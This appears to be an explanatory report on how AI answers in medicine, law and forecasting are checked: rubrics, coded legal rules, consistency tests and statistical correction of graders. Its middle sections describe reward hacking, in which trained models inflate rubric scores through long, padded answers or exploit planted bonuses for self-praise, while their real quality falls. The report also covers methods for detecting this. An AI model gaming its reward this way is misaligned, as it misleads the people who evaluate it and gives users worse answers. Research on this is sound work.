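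*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric for a question about only the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common arm injury in toddlers. Some of the 16 criteria require a brief answer that keeps to the age range. Others require the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. A doctor who replied "usually between one and four" would miss most of the points.

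The judges' preference for the untrained model may partly reflect their instructions, which were to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That rule is sensible, but it makes this preference more likely. The overall rating fell much less on HealthBench's questions, from 4.64 to 4.41, perhaps because the answers there grew to only about 3,400 characters.

### How easy points make up for a missed decision

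*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger decline with Qwen3-4B, another small open-weight model. The researchers trained it on RubricHub's medical rubrics and tested it on both kinds of HealthBench criteria, neither of which it had trained on. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria written for individual conversations, which resemble those used in training. But it fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the consensus criteria, the general ones that several physicians had agreed on.

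In one test, a parent wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that conversation. One criterion is that an emergency referral shouldn't be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care.

As in the heart attack example, points for lesser items can make up for a missed decision. With this invented rubric for the fever message, they give the worse answer the higher score.

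| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to get urgent care if the baby is under three months old | 10 | Met | Not met |
| Asks how old the baby is | 6 | Met | Met |
| Gives seven tips for care at home, such as offering fluids | 2 each | One met | All met |
| Score | | 18/30 = 60% | 20/30 = 67% |

A training step that compared the two would make answers like B more likely.

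The tips are also easier for a small model to learn, because adding a sentence about fluids doesn't require the medical judgement that urgent-care advice does. Suppose the model gives the right advice on urgent care 30% of the time and mentions fluids 20% of the time. Mentioning fluids every time would add an average of 1.6 points per answer (80% of 2), while getting the urgent-care advice right 40% of the time would add only 1 point (10% of 10).

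Neither changing the weights of the criteria nor limiting the length of answers helped much. When the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria and removed the points for formatting and duplicates, the consensus score was 25.3, slightly lower than before. Limiting length made answers 42% shorter, but the consensus score rose only to 27.1.

### Grouping the criteria

ProRubric, the researchers' solution, has a language model sort each rubric into two to five groups before training. An answer gets a group's points only if it meets every requirement in the group. The language model also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, a condition under which the answer gets no points for that group, whatever else it contains.

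In the fever example, the first two criteria could form one group and the seven tips another. Answer A would get the 16 points for the first group (53%), and Answer B would get the 14 points for the second (47%). If the second group also had the clause "fails if the advice could delay urgent care", Answer B would score zero.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs for each method.

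| Training reward | Rubric score | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall grade for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping with failure clauses slightly improved the rubric score and recovered 38% of the loss on the consensus criteria, but the model was still much worse on those criteria than before training.

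Part of the reason is that the software still adds the groups' scores together. One training question comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorted the question's 32 criteria into four groups, worth 59 points for recognising the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for the tests to expect and 20 for clear communication. An answer that failed to send the patient for urgent care could still score 174 out of 233, or about 75%.

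The groups may not be essential. In the last row of the table, the grader read the whole list of criteria and gave the answer one grade from 1 to 10, which worked about as well. Removing the failure clauses lowered performance by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The improvement seems to come mainly from no longer scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results.

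*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore attributes the decline to the weighted sum, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to missing criteria. The results partly support both explanations. When the researchers kept the weighted sum but added a criterion that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking, the consensus score rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did when they grouped the original criteria. Combining the extra criterion with ProRubric raised the score to 43.1. The researchers don't count this as part of their method, because the extra criterion covers nearly the same things as the consensus criteria used in the test.

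Another option is to penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 on the consensus criteria and had a rubric score of 30.5. The penalty avoided most of the loss but gave up about half of the gain.

A simpler use of the rubrics did better still in medicine. The researchers trained the model to imitate a fixed collection of answers, each the highest-scoring of six candidates under its rubric. The model then scored 66.3 on the consensus criteria, well above the untrained model, and roughly matched ProRubric on HealthBench as a whole. Perhaps the rubric does less harm here because the model can't keep finding new ways to raise its score. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its score fell by 5 points, and that of a larger model trained the same way fell by 12.

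### Judges who disagree

The size of the decline depends heavily on which model does the marking. The researchers had three models mark answers against the consensus criteria.

| Grader | Untrained | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 20.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 75.9 |

All three graders rank the untrained model first and the model trained with a weighted sum last, so the order is fairly well supported. But the loss from training with a weighted sum is 28 points when DeepSeek grades the answers and 8 when the grader is Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training grader. The main results use DeepSeek, which agrees with physicians slightly less than they agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a measure like macro F1). The gap is widest on criteria about the complexity of a response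 (0.45 against 0.57), which is a weakness in a study of models whose answers have become several times longer.

In science, the judges, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna, disagree even about whether training helped. They compared 300 pairs of answers without seeing a rubric. Each pair had one answer from the untrained model and one from the model trained with a weighted sum.

| Judge | Preferred untrained | No clear preference | Preferred trained |
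|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 35 | 262 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 151 | 134 | 15 |

The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek apparently gave credit for the extra material, and GPT-5.6-luna didn't. Scientists might also disagree about its value, since a researcher surveying a field may want every method listed, while a student may want the main idea. In medicine, both judges rated the untrained model above the one trained with a weighted sum, but only one rated it above ProRubric.

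Neither study had clinicians mark the trained models' answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with experts, but on answers by older GPT-4 models. The models they trained were also small. A more capable model might actually meet the difficult criteria more often, or it might find shortcuts that the judges miss.

### Removing criteria at random

A model can more easily learn to exploit a criterion that earns it points at every training step. For example, opening every answer with a bulleted summary might always satisfy "well organised". Yang and colleagues therefore remove a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. They grade all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores are still comparable.

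The models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger grader, scored them on questions from other benchmarks. The table gives its scores for the largest model.

| | All criteria | About half removed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best score | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, average late in training | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, best score | 67.5 | 69.8 |
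| Science, average late in training | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Removing criteria made the late decline smaller but hardly changed the best score in medicine. Stopping ordinary medical training at its peak, around step 240, would have produced a model that scored higher than this method's late average. Finding the peak requires a better grader than the one used in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, but a developer can afford it for occasional checks.

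Random removal works less well when several criteria repeat the same requirement. If two criteria both reward a step-by-step layout and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Removing such duplicates together raises this to 50%, and in the researchers' tests it improved the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Most of these comparisons use one training run per setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

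All three studies used RubricHub's rubrics for their medical training, so they don't show whether training on rubrics written by physicians would do as much damage.

### Detecting reward hacking during training

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without an outside grader. They show the model the rubric, have it write ten answers to each question, and calculate how likely it would have been to write those answers without the rubric. As training succeeds, the likelihoods with and without the rubric become more similar. They propose stopping when the gap between them stops shrinking. In their runs, this happened within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

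In the same test, the panel gave the untrained model 25% on the medical rubrics. After training with the weak grader, the model scored 38% at best. But the untrained model scored 75% when it was shown the criteria. Much of the difficulty is therefore in identifying what a good answer should contain, although a model that has seen the criteria can also repeat them without understanding them.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a testbed called CHERRL to study how reward hacking begins. They deliberately added a known flaw to the reward, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and tracked the score with and without the bonus. They tried four flaws on each of two datasets with Qwen3-4B, and the model exploited the flaw in six of the eight cases.

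On HealthBench, the model began to exploit a bonus for good wishes at around step 68, one for particular words at step 91 and one for self-praise at step 460. Exploitation began sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training reinforced the two together. The self-praise bonus did the most damage, lowering the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without an added bonus raised it to 47.4.

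Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that reads the training logs, compares early answers with late ones and estimates when the hacking began. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. The main comparison includes only runs with hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms during normal training.

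## What else can be checked in law and policy?

A database lookup can expose an invented court case, but it can't show whether a memo applies the law correctly or a policy brief estimates costs correctly. Lawyers have written rubrics for such work, much as physicians did for HealthBench. Where a law sets out a calculation, programmers can write code that computes the correct amount. When nobody knows the right answer, software can still check whether a model's answers to several related questions contradict each other.

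### Rubrics from lawyers and financial professionals

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 questions on law and finance and 19,356 criteria for marking the answers. All the lawyers had a law degree, and the finance contributors had a master's degree, a professional qualification for investment analysts or at least six years' experience. Both groups based the questions on their own work, such as whether a client should go to court or to arbitration. The scoring follows HealthBench. Some criteria deduct points for irrelevance, such as discussing a section of the US tax code that has no bearing on the question.

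A second expert reviewed and edited the work, and an independent expert then accepted or rejected each criterion. The experts agreed on 93.9% of the criteria. Few can therefore be plainly wrong, but a reviewer who only accepts or rejects the listed criteria may not notice missing ones.

Experts found it harder to agree on whether an answer met a criterion. Two experts and three model graders marked GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 of the questions.

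| Grader | Kappa with the experts | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini to grade PRBench because it was cheap. o4-mini's macro F1 is well above the 0.709 that OpenAI's grader reached on HealthBench's consensus criteria. PRBench's criteria concern the details of one question, which are probably easier to find in an answer.

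In November 2025 the best models scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the harder half of the questions, they scored 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law. They did better at following instructions than at getting the law or the figures right. Web search raised the score of OpenAI's o3 on the hard legal questions from 0.35 to 0.40 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.30 to 0.26. The researchers think some models relied too much on their sources and didn't put together a coherent answer.

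ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026) contains 1,346 professional tasks, including 215 in law and 244 in finance. An expert wrote each task and a reference answer, a language model drafted grading criteria from them, and experts revised the draft. Models write poor criteria when the most important requirement is unstated, but here the model could work from an expert's answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro marks the answers. For each task, it also receives an answer by GPT-5 that experts have already marked, with their reasons. The expert marking takes so much time that ByteDance did it for only 245 tasks. To test Gemini's marking, the researchers subtracted the share of cases in which it disagreed with experts from the share in which it agreed, and got 52%. If there were no ties, it agreed 76% of the time and disagreed 24%.

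In law, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.5%, ByteDance's own Doubao 2.0 Pro 65.1% and GPT-5.4 64.8%. The grader disagrees with experts too often to reliably rank scores this close. GPT-5.4's lead in finance, at 84.7% against 73.8% for the next model, is more convincing.

Like HealthBench, both tests give partial credit. Vals AI's *tax agent bench*, a test of US tax questions, reports scores with and without partial credit. Claude Fable 5.1 earned between 73% and 88% of the credit in the four categories where it led, but only 49% of its answers passed every check in the rubric, a share no other model exceeded.

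### Turning a benefit rule into a program

Some legal questions do have an answer that a computer can calculate. Take this invented rule for a childcare benefit:

1. A parent receives €150 a month for each child under 12 who lives with them.
2. The total falls by €1 for every €10 of monthly income above €2,000.
3. A parent may deduct reasonable childcare costs from monthly income.
4. Paragraph 2 does not apply to a parent who receives a disability pension.

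A programmer could write it as follows.

```
income    = monthly_income - reasonable_childcare_costs
reduction = 0 if disability_pension, otherwise max(0, income - 2000) / 10
benefit   = max(0, 150 * children_under_12 - reduction)
```

The code is short, but it mixes the four paragraphs together, so a lawyer would have trouble comparing it with the statute. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language in which each paragraph of the law has its own piece of code. As in statutes, a general rule applies unless a more specific one overrides it, so the programmer can write paragraph 2 as it stands and add paragraph 4 as an exception. The language's developers used it for complex parts of the US tax code and for French family benefits.

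Suppose Maria has children aged 7 and 10 and no disability pension. Her income this month is €2,900, including a one-off bonus of €1,000, and she pays €400 for childcare. The program deducts the €400, which leaves €2,500. That is €500 over the limit, so her €300 falls by €50 to €250.

To get this far, someone had to answer three questions that the program can't. The table shows what happens if only one answer changes.

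| Question | Answer used above | Another possible answer | Benefit then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is €400 for childcare "reasonable"? | Yes | Only €250 of it | €235 |
| Does the older child live with Maria or with her father? | With Maria | With her father | €100 |
| Does "monthly income" mean this month's income or the average over the year? | This month's | The average, €1,983 | €300 |

"Reasonable" is an open term, so an official has to judge whether Maria could have found cheaper care. Where the child lives is a disputed fact, so a tribunal may have to hear both parents. The law can be read as defining "monthly income" in two ways, and a court may have to choose between them. Programmers have to choose too, because the code must use one definition. If they do so without asking a lawyer, they have in effect interpreted the statute for everyone who claims.

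The program is still useful in a disputed case. It shows that Maria's argument about childcare costs is worth €15 a month and the one about where her child lives is worth €150. It can also rule out wrong answers. If a language model calculates that Maria will get €260, that figure is wrong because no combination of the answers in the table produces it.

### Who confirms that the code matches the law?

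SARA, a research dataset from 2020, shows how much work people do before such a program runs. It contains nine sections of the US tax code and several hundred short invented cases, with questions such as how much tax a person owes. The researchers translated the sections by hand into Prolog, a language for logical rules, and the resulting program could solve all the cases. But they had also translated the facts of the cases, so a person had already decided that a sentence about someone's home and family matched a particular legal category.

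Translating the law itself into code is error-prone, according to *CUTECat* (2024), which describes a tool that generates test cases for Catala programs. The tool runs the program on an example, records which conditions it met, and then looks for another that meets different ones. For Maria's benefit, it might try incomes just below and just above €2,000. On code for real French and US laws, the tool produced hundreds of thousands of different cases in less than seven hours of computing time.

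Such tests can find a case that makes the program fail, but they can't detect that the programmer typed 13 instead of 12 as the age limit, because the program will still run and pay the wrong families. A lawyer has to compare each paragraph of the law with its code, work out the correct result for some of the test cases, and repeat both steps when parliament amends the law. After that, the same program can be used for every claimant, unlike a rubric written for a single conversation.

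Governments also use coded rules to estimate what a policy would cost. A microsimulation model, such as EUROMOD for EU countries, applies tax and benefit rules to a large sample of households, once under current law and once with the proposed change. It then scales the difference up to the whole population.

Suppose a policy brief proposes raising the childcare benefit from €150 to €160 and estimates the cost by multiplying the extra €10 by the number of children whose parents already receive it. A microsimulation would show that this estimate is too low because it omits parents who would newly qualify. For example, a parent with one child and €3,550 left after childcare costs now gets nothing, because the reduction of €155 is more than the benefit, but she would get €5 under the proposal. The microsimulation still wouldn't account for parents who respond by working fewer hours unless an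 economist supplied an assumption about how many would. Economists often disagree about such assumptions, and rerunning the program can't settle which is right.

### Can language models calculate taxes?

Once a program gives reliable results, it can check a language model's calculations without an expert. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 51 fairly simple, invented US tax returns that tax specialists had written to test their company's software. Each model received all the information it needed, and software compared the main lines of its return with the correct amounts.

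Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of four models, got 81% of the lines on tax returns right but only 32% of whole returns, because one mistake often carried through to later lines. Allowing an error of up to $5 on each line raised its share of correct returns to 52%.

Many of the small errors came from calculating the tax with bracket rates instead of looking it up in the official table. In one case, Claude Opus 4 calculated the tax on $26,000 for a single parent by applying 10% to the first $16,550 and 12% to the rest, which gives $2,789. Most people would consider this method correct, but the return was wrong because the official instructions require anyone with less than $100,000 of taxable income to use the table, which gives $2,792 for all incomes from $26,000 to $26,050.

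Bock and colleagues point out that the US tax authority publishes its rules only in English and has no calculation program of its own, so there is no official answer key. Specialists at Column Tax wrote the expected results, and the company's software confirmed them. If the specialists and the software made the same mistake about an instruction, a model's correct answer would be marked wrong. Column Tax also has a commercial interest in finding that people still need tax software.

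Newer models do much better, though on a different test. *TaxBench*, from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, gives an AI agent an empty return and withholds some of the facts. The agent has to notice what is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the exact question. DAPLab reports that Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final outcome in 81.8% of cases. Accountants had marked certain fields for checking, and Claude Opus 5.5 did best on these, getting all of them right in 64.0% of cases. The test was still under development in July 2026, so these figures may change.

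### Tests that need no correct answer

Most legal judgements and forecasts cannot be checked directly by a program. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for contradictions instead. The correct answers to some questions must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers. If a model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong.

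The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each suspect should get bail. They then made clearly better or worse versions of each record, for example by adding earlier crimes, without changing the suspect's other details. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail but would have granted it to the same person with a worse record. A judge can see that something is wrong in such a case without knowing the right decision.

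The researchers also tested a smaller model, trained to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Rewording a fact chosen at random rarely changed the prediction. But when they reworded the fact that the model relied on most, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. They had checked by hand that the rewording kept the meaning, so the predictions should not have changed. Both models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

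Deciding which changes to a question should not affect the answer can take legal knowledge. For *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write eight variants of each question about Canadian law. Four keep the facts but change the emphasis or the person asking. For example, the landlord rather than the tenant might ask about entering a flat without notice. The other four change a small fact, which may make different precedents relevant. Law students and a paralegal then wrote the reference answers.

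Two answers based on the same facts may cite different cases and both be sound. Experts who examined the search results for 30 of the questions found relevant cases that the automatic score had counted as wrong. A consistency test that treated every difference in cited cases as an error would therefore flag some sound answers.

### Do a model's forecasts add up?

Forecasts are easier to test because probability has exact rules. Fluri and colleagues checked four of these rules. The table gives the share of questions on which the models broke each rule badly, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

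| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1 | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 31% | 13% |
| A total that can only grow, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, never falls in later years | 42% | 16% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 69% | 59% |

Randomness explained less than a fifth of the bad violations in the rewording test. The researchers then told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Bad violations of the negation rule fell from 11% to 3%, but those of the rewording rule rose from 13% to 17%. Improving a model's results on one test may not make it more consistent in general.

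In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues extended the method to ten rules and measured each violation by the profit a gambler could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives both main US parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency and will buy or sell bets at those odds. A gambler sells it two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and one paying $1 if the Republicans do. He collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so he gains at least 20 cents. The researchers counted a violation if it was at least as bad as giving the two parties 110% in total. OpenAI's o1-mini broke the negation rule this badly on more than half of the questions.

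Better forecasters tended to be more consistent. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Across the forecasters, the correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. But the negation rule was a poor predictor of accuracy, and on questions drawn from news articles, forecasters that followed it more closely were slightly less accurate.

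Current systems still make contradictory forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it separately for the probability of an event and of its negation. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but the sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) seems to contradict this, because most of the models it tested were highly consistent. But it compared the probabilities that a model gave to the possible outcomes of a single event, such as the teams that might win a championship. A model can make these add up to 100% more easily when it sees the whole list than when it gets each question separately.

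### Consistent and still wrong

Finding a contradiction is easier than correcting it. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts can't both be right, because anyone who wins by five has also won by one. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it wrong.

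The researchers compared several ways of removing contradictions from GPT-5.1's forecasts. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the rule that probabilities sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Have an untrained language model revise the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Make the smallest change that removes the contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
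| Average ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to revise the forecasts after reading the reasons for them | −9.3% | −86% |

Two methods removed every contradiction, but one of them made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model gained the most accuracy, though its gain fell to 2.7% without the reasons behind the forecasts. Most of the improvement therefore came from weighing that evidence.

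A forecaster can also be consistent without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording tests. Similarly, a model that refused bail to everyone would pass a test of whether it ever favours a suspect with a worse record.

An inconsistent forecaster can be more accurate than a consistent one. Suppose one forecaster gives a bill a 20% chance of passing and an 80% chance of failing, while another gives it an 80% chance of passing and a 30% chance of failing. Only the first forecaster's probabilities add up to 100%. But if the bill passes, the first forecaster's average Brier score on the two questions is 0.64 and the second's is 0.065, where lower is better.

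Consistency tests need little expert time because software can generate thousands of related questions and check whether the answers agree. But when two answers conflict, an expert still has to work out which is wrong, and she still needs to read the advice even if it passes.

### Scoring a forecast after the event

Many forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known. Suppose a city council is considering a limit on rents, and a model gives a 70% chance that the limit would cut rental construction by at least 10% within three years. If construction falls that much, the forecast's Brier score is 0.09 (lower is better). Otherwise it is 0.49. One result proves little, since a good forecaster's 70% predictions should fail three times in ten, but average scores over hundreds of forecasts show which forecasters are more reliable.

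But the council has to vote next month, and the score won't arrive for three years. The council could look at the model's record on earlier questions, but such records mostly cover events that were settled quickly. The questions Yuan and colleagues used, for example, were resolved between May and July 2026. A model that predicts next month's interest rate well may still be bad at predicting the effects of a rent limit.

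If the council rejects the limit, nobody can score the forecast. A forecast can also change the outcome, a problem that Fluri and colleagues say their tests don't handle. If the council believes the warning and pays builders to make up the shortfall, building may not fall, and a useful forecast would then get a bad score.

Even with a perfect forecast, two councillors could agree on every number in the brief and still vote differently because they disagree about whether current tenants or people looking for a flat should come first.

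## How much expert work does each check remove?

A hospital considering an automated check needs to know how much of its doctors' time the check would save and how many errors would still reach patients. The time that remains has one part for each of the four jobs that experts do:

expert time = writing the standard + reviewing flagged answers + auditing a sample + settling disputes

The errors that remain depend on the check's coverage and on its sensitivity to the errors it covers:

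errors left = original errors × (1 − coverage × sensitivity)

The second formula assumes that a doctor corrects every flagged error and never sees the answers that pass.

### A thousand answers

Suppose a language model has written 1,000 answers, 200 of which contain one serious error each. A doctor who reads an answer in full takes 10 minutes and finds any error, so reading them all takes her 167 hours. With a check, she looks only at the flagged point in a flagged answer, which takes 5 minutes per flag. One flag in ten takes another 15 minutes because she has to consult a colleague. She also audits 50 unflagged answers by reading them in full.

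In this example, 200 of 1,000 answers contain an error. A reference lookup covers 20% of the errors and catches 90% of those, or 36. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 960 answers. A rubric covers 70% of the errors and catches 80% of those, or 112, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 860 answers. Writing a rubric takes 18 minutes, the median time per case that clinicians reported to Shah and colleagues in the Hyperscribe study. All the other numbers are invented.

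| Method | Standard | Flags | Audit | Disputes | Total hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor reads everything | – | – | – | – | 167 | 0 |
| Reference lookup | 0 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 17 | 164 |
| Rubrics for 1,000 patients, one answer each | 300 | 17 | 8 | 5 | 330 | 88 |
| Rubrics for 10 patients, 100 answers each | 3 | 17 | 8 | 5 | 33 | 88 |

The lookup cuts the doctor's time by 90% but leaves 82% of the errors. Without it, she could have read 104 randomly chosen answers in the same 17 hours and found about 21 errors. With it, she corrects 36 and her audit turns up about nine more, so the lookup roughly doubles the number of errors she catches per hour. But if the hospital can't accept the remaining errors, she has to read every answer anyway, and the lookup saves only the time she would have spent searching for references.

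An audit of 50 answers is also too small to show that the rest are safe. Even if the expert found no errors in it, as many as 6% of the unflagged answers could be faulty. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% are faulty, she would have to read about 300 answers without finding an error, which would take 50 hours. The number she must read hardly changes with the size of the collection, so an audit saves a hospital with 100,000 answers a much larger share of the time needed to read them all than it saves a hospital with 500.

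### When a passed check makes reviewers less careful

Many hospitals would prefer doctors to keep reading every answer, with the check as an extra safeguard. This can backfire if doctors read an answer less carefully once it has passed the check.

Suppose, more realistically, that a doctor working alone catches 90% of the 200 errors and misses 20. With the lookup, she corrects the 36 flagged errors, which leaves 164 in answers marked as passed. If she still catches 90% of those, she misses 16. If the mark makes her less careful and she catches 88%, she misses about 20, the same number as without the check. If she catches 80%, she misses 33.

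Breast screening trials have measured both the time that software saves radiologists and the danger of their relying on it too much. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 80,000 women, software sorted mammograms into those that needed two radiologists and those that needed only one. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found somewhat more cancers than under the usual system, where two of them read every scan.

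In a less reassuring experiment, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggested rating was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%. A suggested diagnosis probably influences a doctor more than a note that the references exist, so the effect of a citation check may be much smaller. But the calculation above shows that even a small effect matters.

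Researchers can count missed cancers because a biopsy or later scan usually settles the diagnosis. Missed errors in a legal memo or treatment plan are harder to count. For example, the study of yes-or-no medical rubrics found that evaluation time fell by more than half, but it measured agreement between raters, not the errors they missed.

### When does a rubric pay for itself?

A rubric saves time if writing it takes less time than it saves on marking. Let w be the time to write it, r the time an expert needs to mark one answer by hand, and f the time per answer that still goes on flags, audits and disputes. The rubric pays for itself once the number of answers exceeds

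w / (r − f).

In the example, w is 18 minutes, r is 10 and f is about 1.8, so the break-even point is 2.2 answers. Using a rubric for a single answer takes the doctor about 20 minutes instead of 10, but using it for three or more saves time overall.

The break-even point is probably higher. Clinicians in the Hyperscribe study spent 67 minutes per case, including both rubrics and the failed attempts. At that rate, a developer would have to score nine answers per case before the rubrics saved any time. Practice may not reduce the time much, since only half of the clinicians said they became faster.

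Shah and colleagues scored 70 notes per case, far more than nine, for a total of 57,610. Divided among these notes, the clinicians' work comes to about one minute each. Marking a note by hand would almost certainly take longer, so the rubrics saved a great deal of time, although the one-minute figure leaves out reviewing flags and auditing the grader. The next version of the product can be scored for only the cost of computing.

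A benchmark without reusable rubrics needs its experts again for each new model. *EuroExec* (2026), in which experts directly judged models' answers to European executives' decision problems, calls this a clear limitation. The organisation loses access to the experts, so it can't feasibly add newer models without repeating the whole study. New experts would also give somewhat different scores.

A rubric is the wrong tool for a hospital checking advice to a new patient. To write one, a doctor has to do most of the work of answering the patient's question herself, and she then uses it only once.

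### Correcting a grader with a small expert sample

Developers often need only the average quality of a system's answers, not a verdict on each one. They can estimate this average with prediction-powered inference, which combines a model grader's marks on every answer with experts' marks on a small random sample.

Suppose an automated grader passes 80% of 10,000 answers. Physicians and the grader then both mark another 200 answers from the same system. The physicians pass 74% and the grader passes 82%. The grader's pass rate is eight points too high on these answers, so the corrected estimate of the system's pass rate is 80% − 8% = 72%.

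estimate = grader's average on the unmarked answers + average of (expert − grader) on the marked answers

The estimate is lower than the physicians' 74% because their sample happened to be slightly easier than the rest. The grader passed 82% of the answers in it and 80% of the others.

If the grader is poor, that two-point difference is mostly noise, and using all of it makes the estimate worse. Statisticians therefore give it a weight, λ:

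estimate = expert average + λ × (grader's average on the unmarked answers − grader's average on the marked answers)

With λ = 1, the estimate is 72%, as before. With λ = 0, it is the physicians' 74%, and the grader has no influence. The estimate is unbiased for any weight chosen in advance. The weight that makes it most precise is

λ = covariance of expert and grader verdicts / ((1 + n/N) × variance of grader verdicts),

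where n is the number of marked answers and N the number of unmarked ones. When N is much larger than n, the variance of the estimate falls to

(1 − ρ²) × the variance with expert marks alone,

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. Collecting more verdicts from the grader can't reduce it any further. The number of expert marks needed for a given precision shrinks by the same factor, a rule of thumb that *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also derives. The table shows what this means for a test that would otherwise need 400 marks.

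| Correlation ρ | Expert marks needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 364 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 204 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 76 | 81% |

A grader that looks accurate may correlate only weakly with the experts. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged about 55,000 pairs of chatbot answers and agreed with people's preferences on 68% of them. If there were no ties and both answers in a pair were equally likely to win, the correlation would be 0.37, which would save only 13% of the marks. The grader for PRBench, a test written by lawyers and financial professionals, had a kappa of about 0.60 with experts. If the grader and the experts pass the same share of items, kappa equals the correlation, and the grader could save roughly 36% of the marks.

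When comparing two systems, how much human work an automatic metric saves depends on how strongly its score differences correlate with people's. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) calculates the difference between two translation systems' scores on each sentence, first with human scores and then with the metric's. If the squared correlation between the two sets of differences is 0.4, the comparison needs about 40% fewer human scores. Even a metric that tends to prefer the worse translation can help, because its weight, λ, can be negative.

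This method reduces the work of auditing a system. The hospital learns that about 28% of the answers are unacceptable, but not which ones. The correction also applies only to the system whose answers the experts marked, so they have to mark a new sample if the developer trains it further.

### Why correction can at best halve the marking

Developers most need help evaluating the newest models, which may be better than any available grader. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that ρ² can't exceed one half if the grader is right no more often than the model it grades. Correction can then at most halve the number of expert marks needed, however many verdicts the grader gives.

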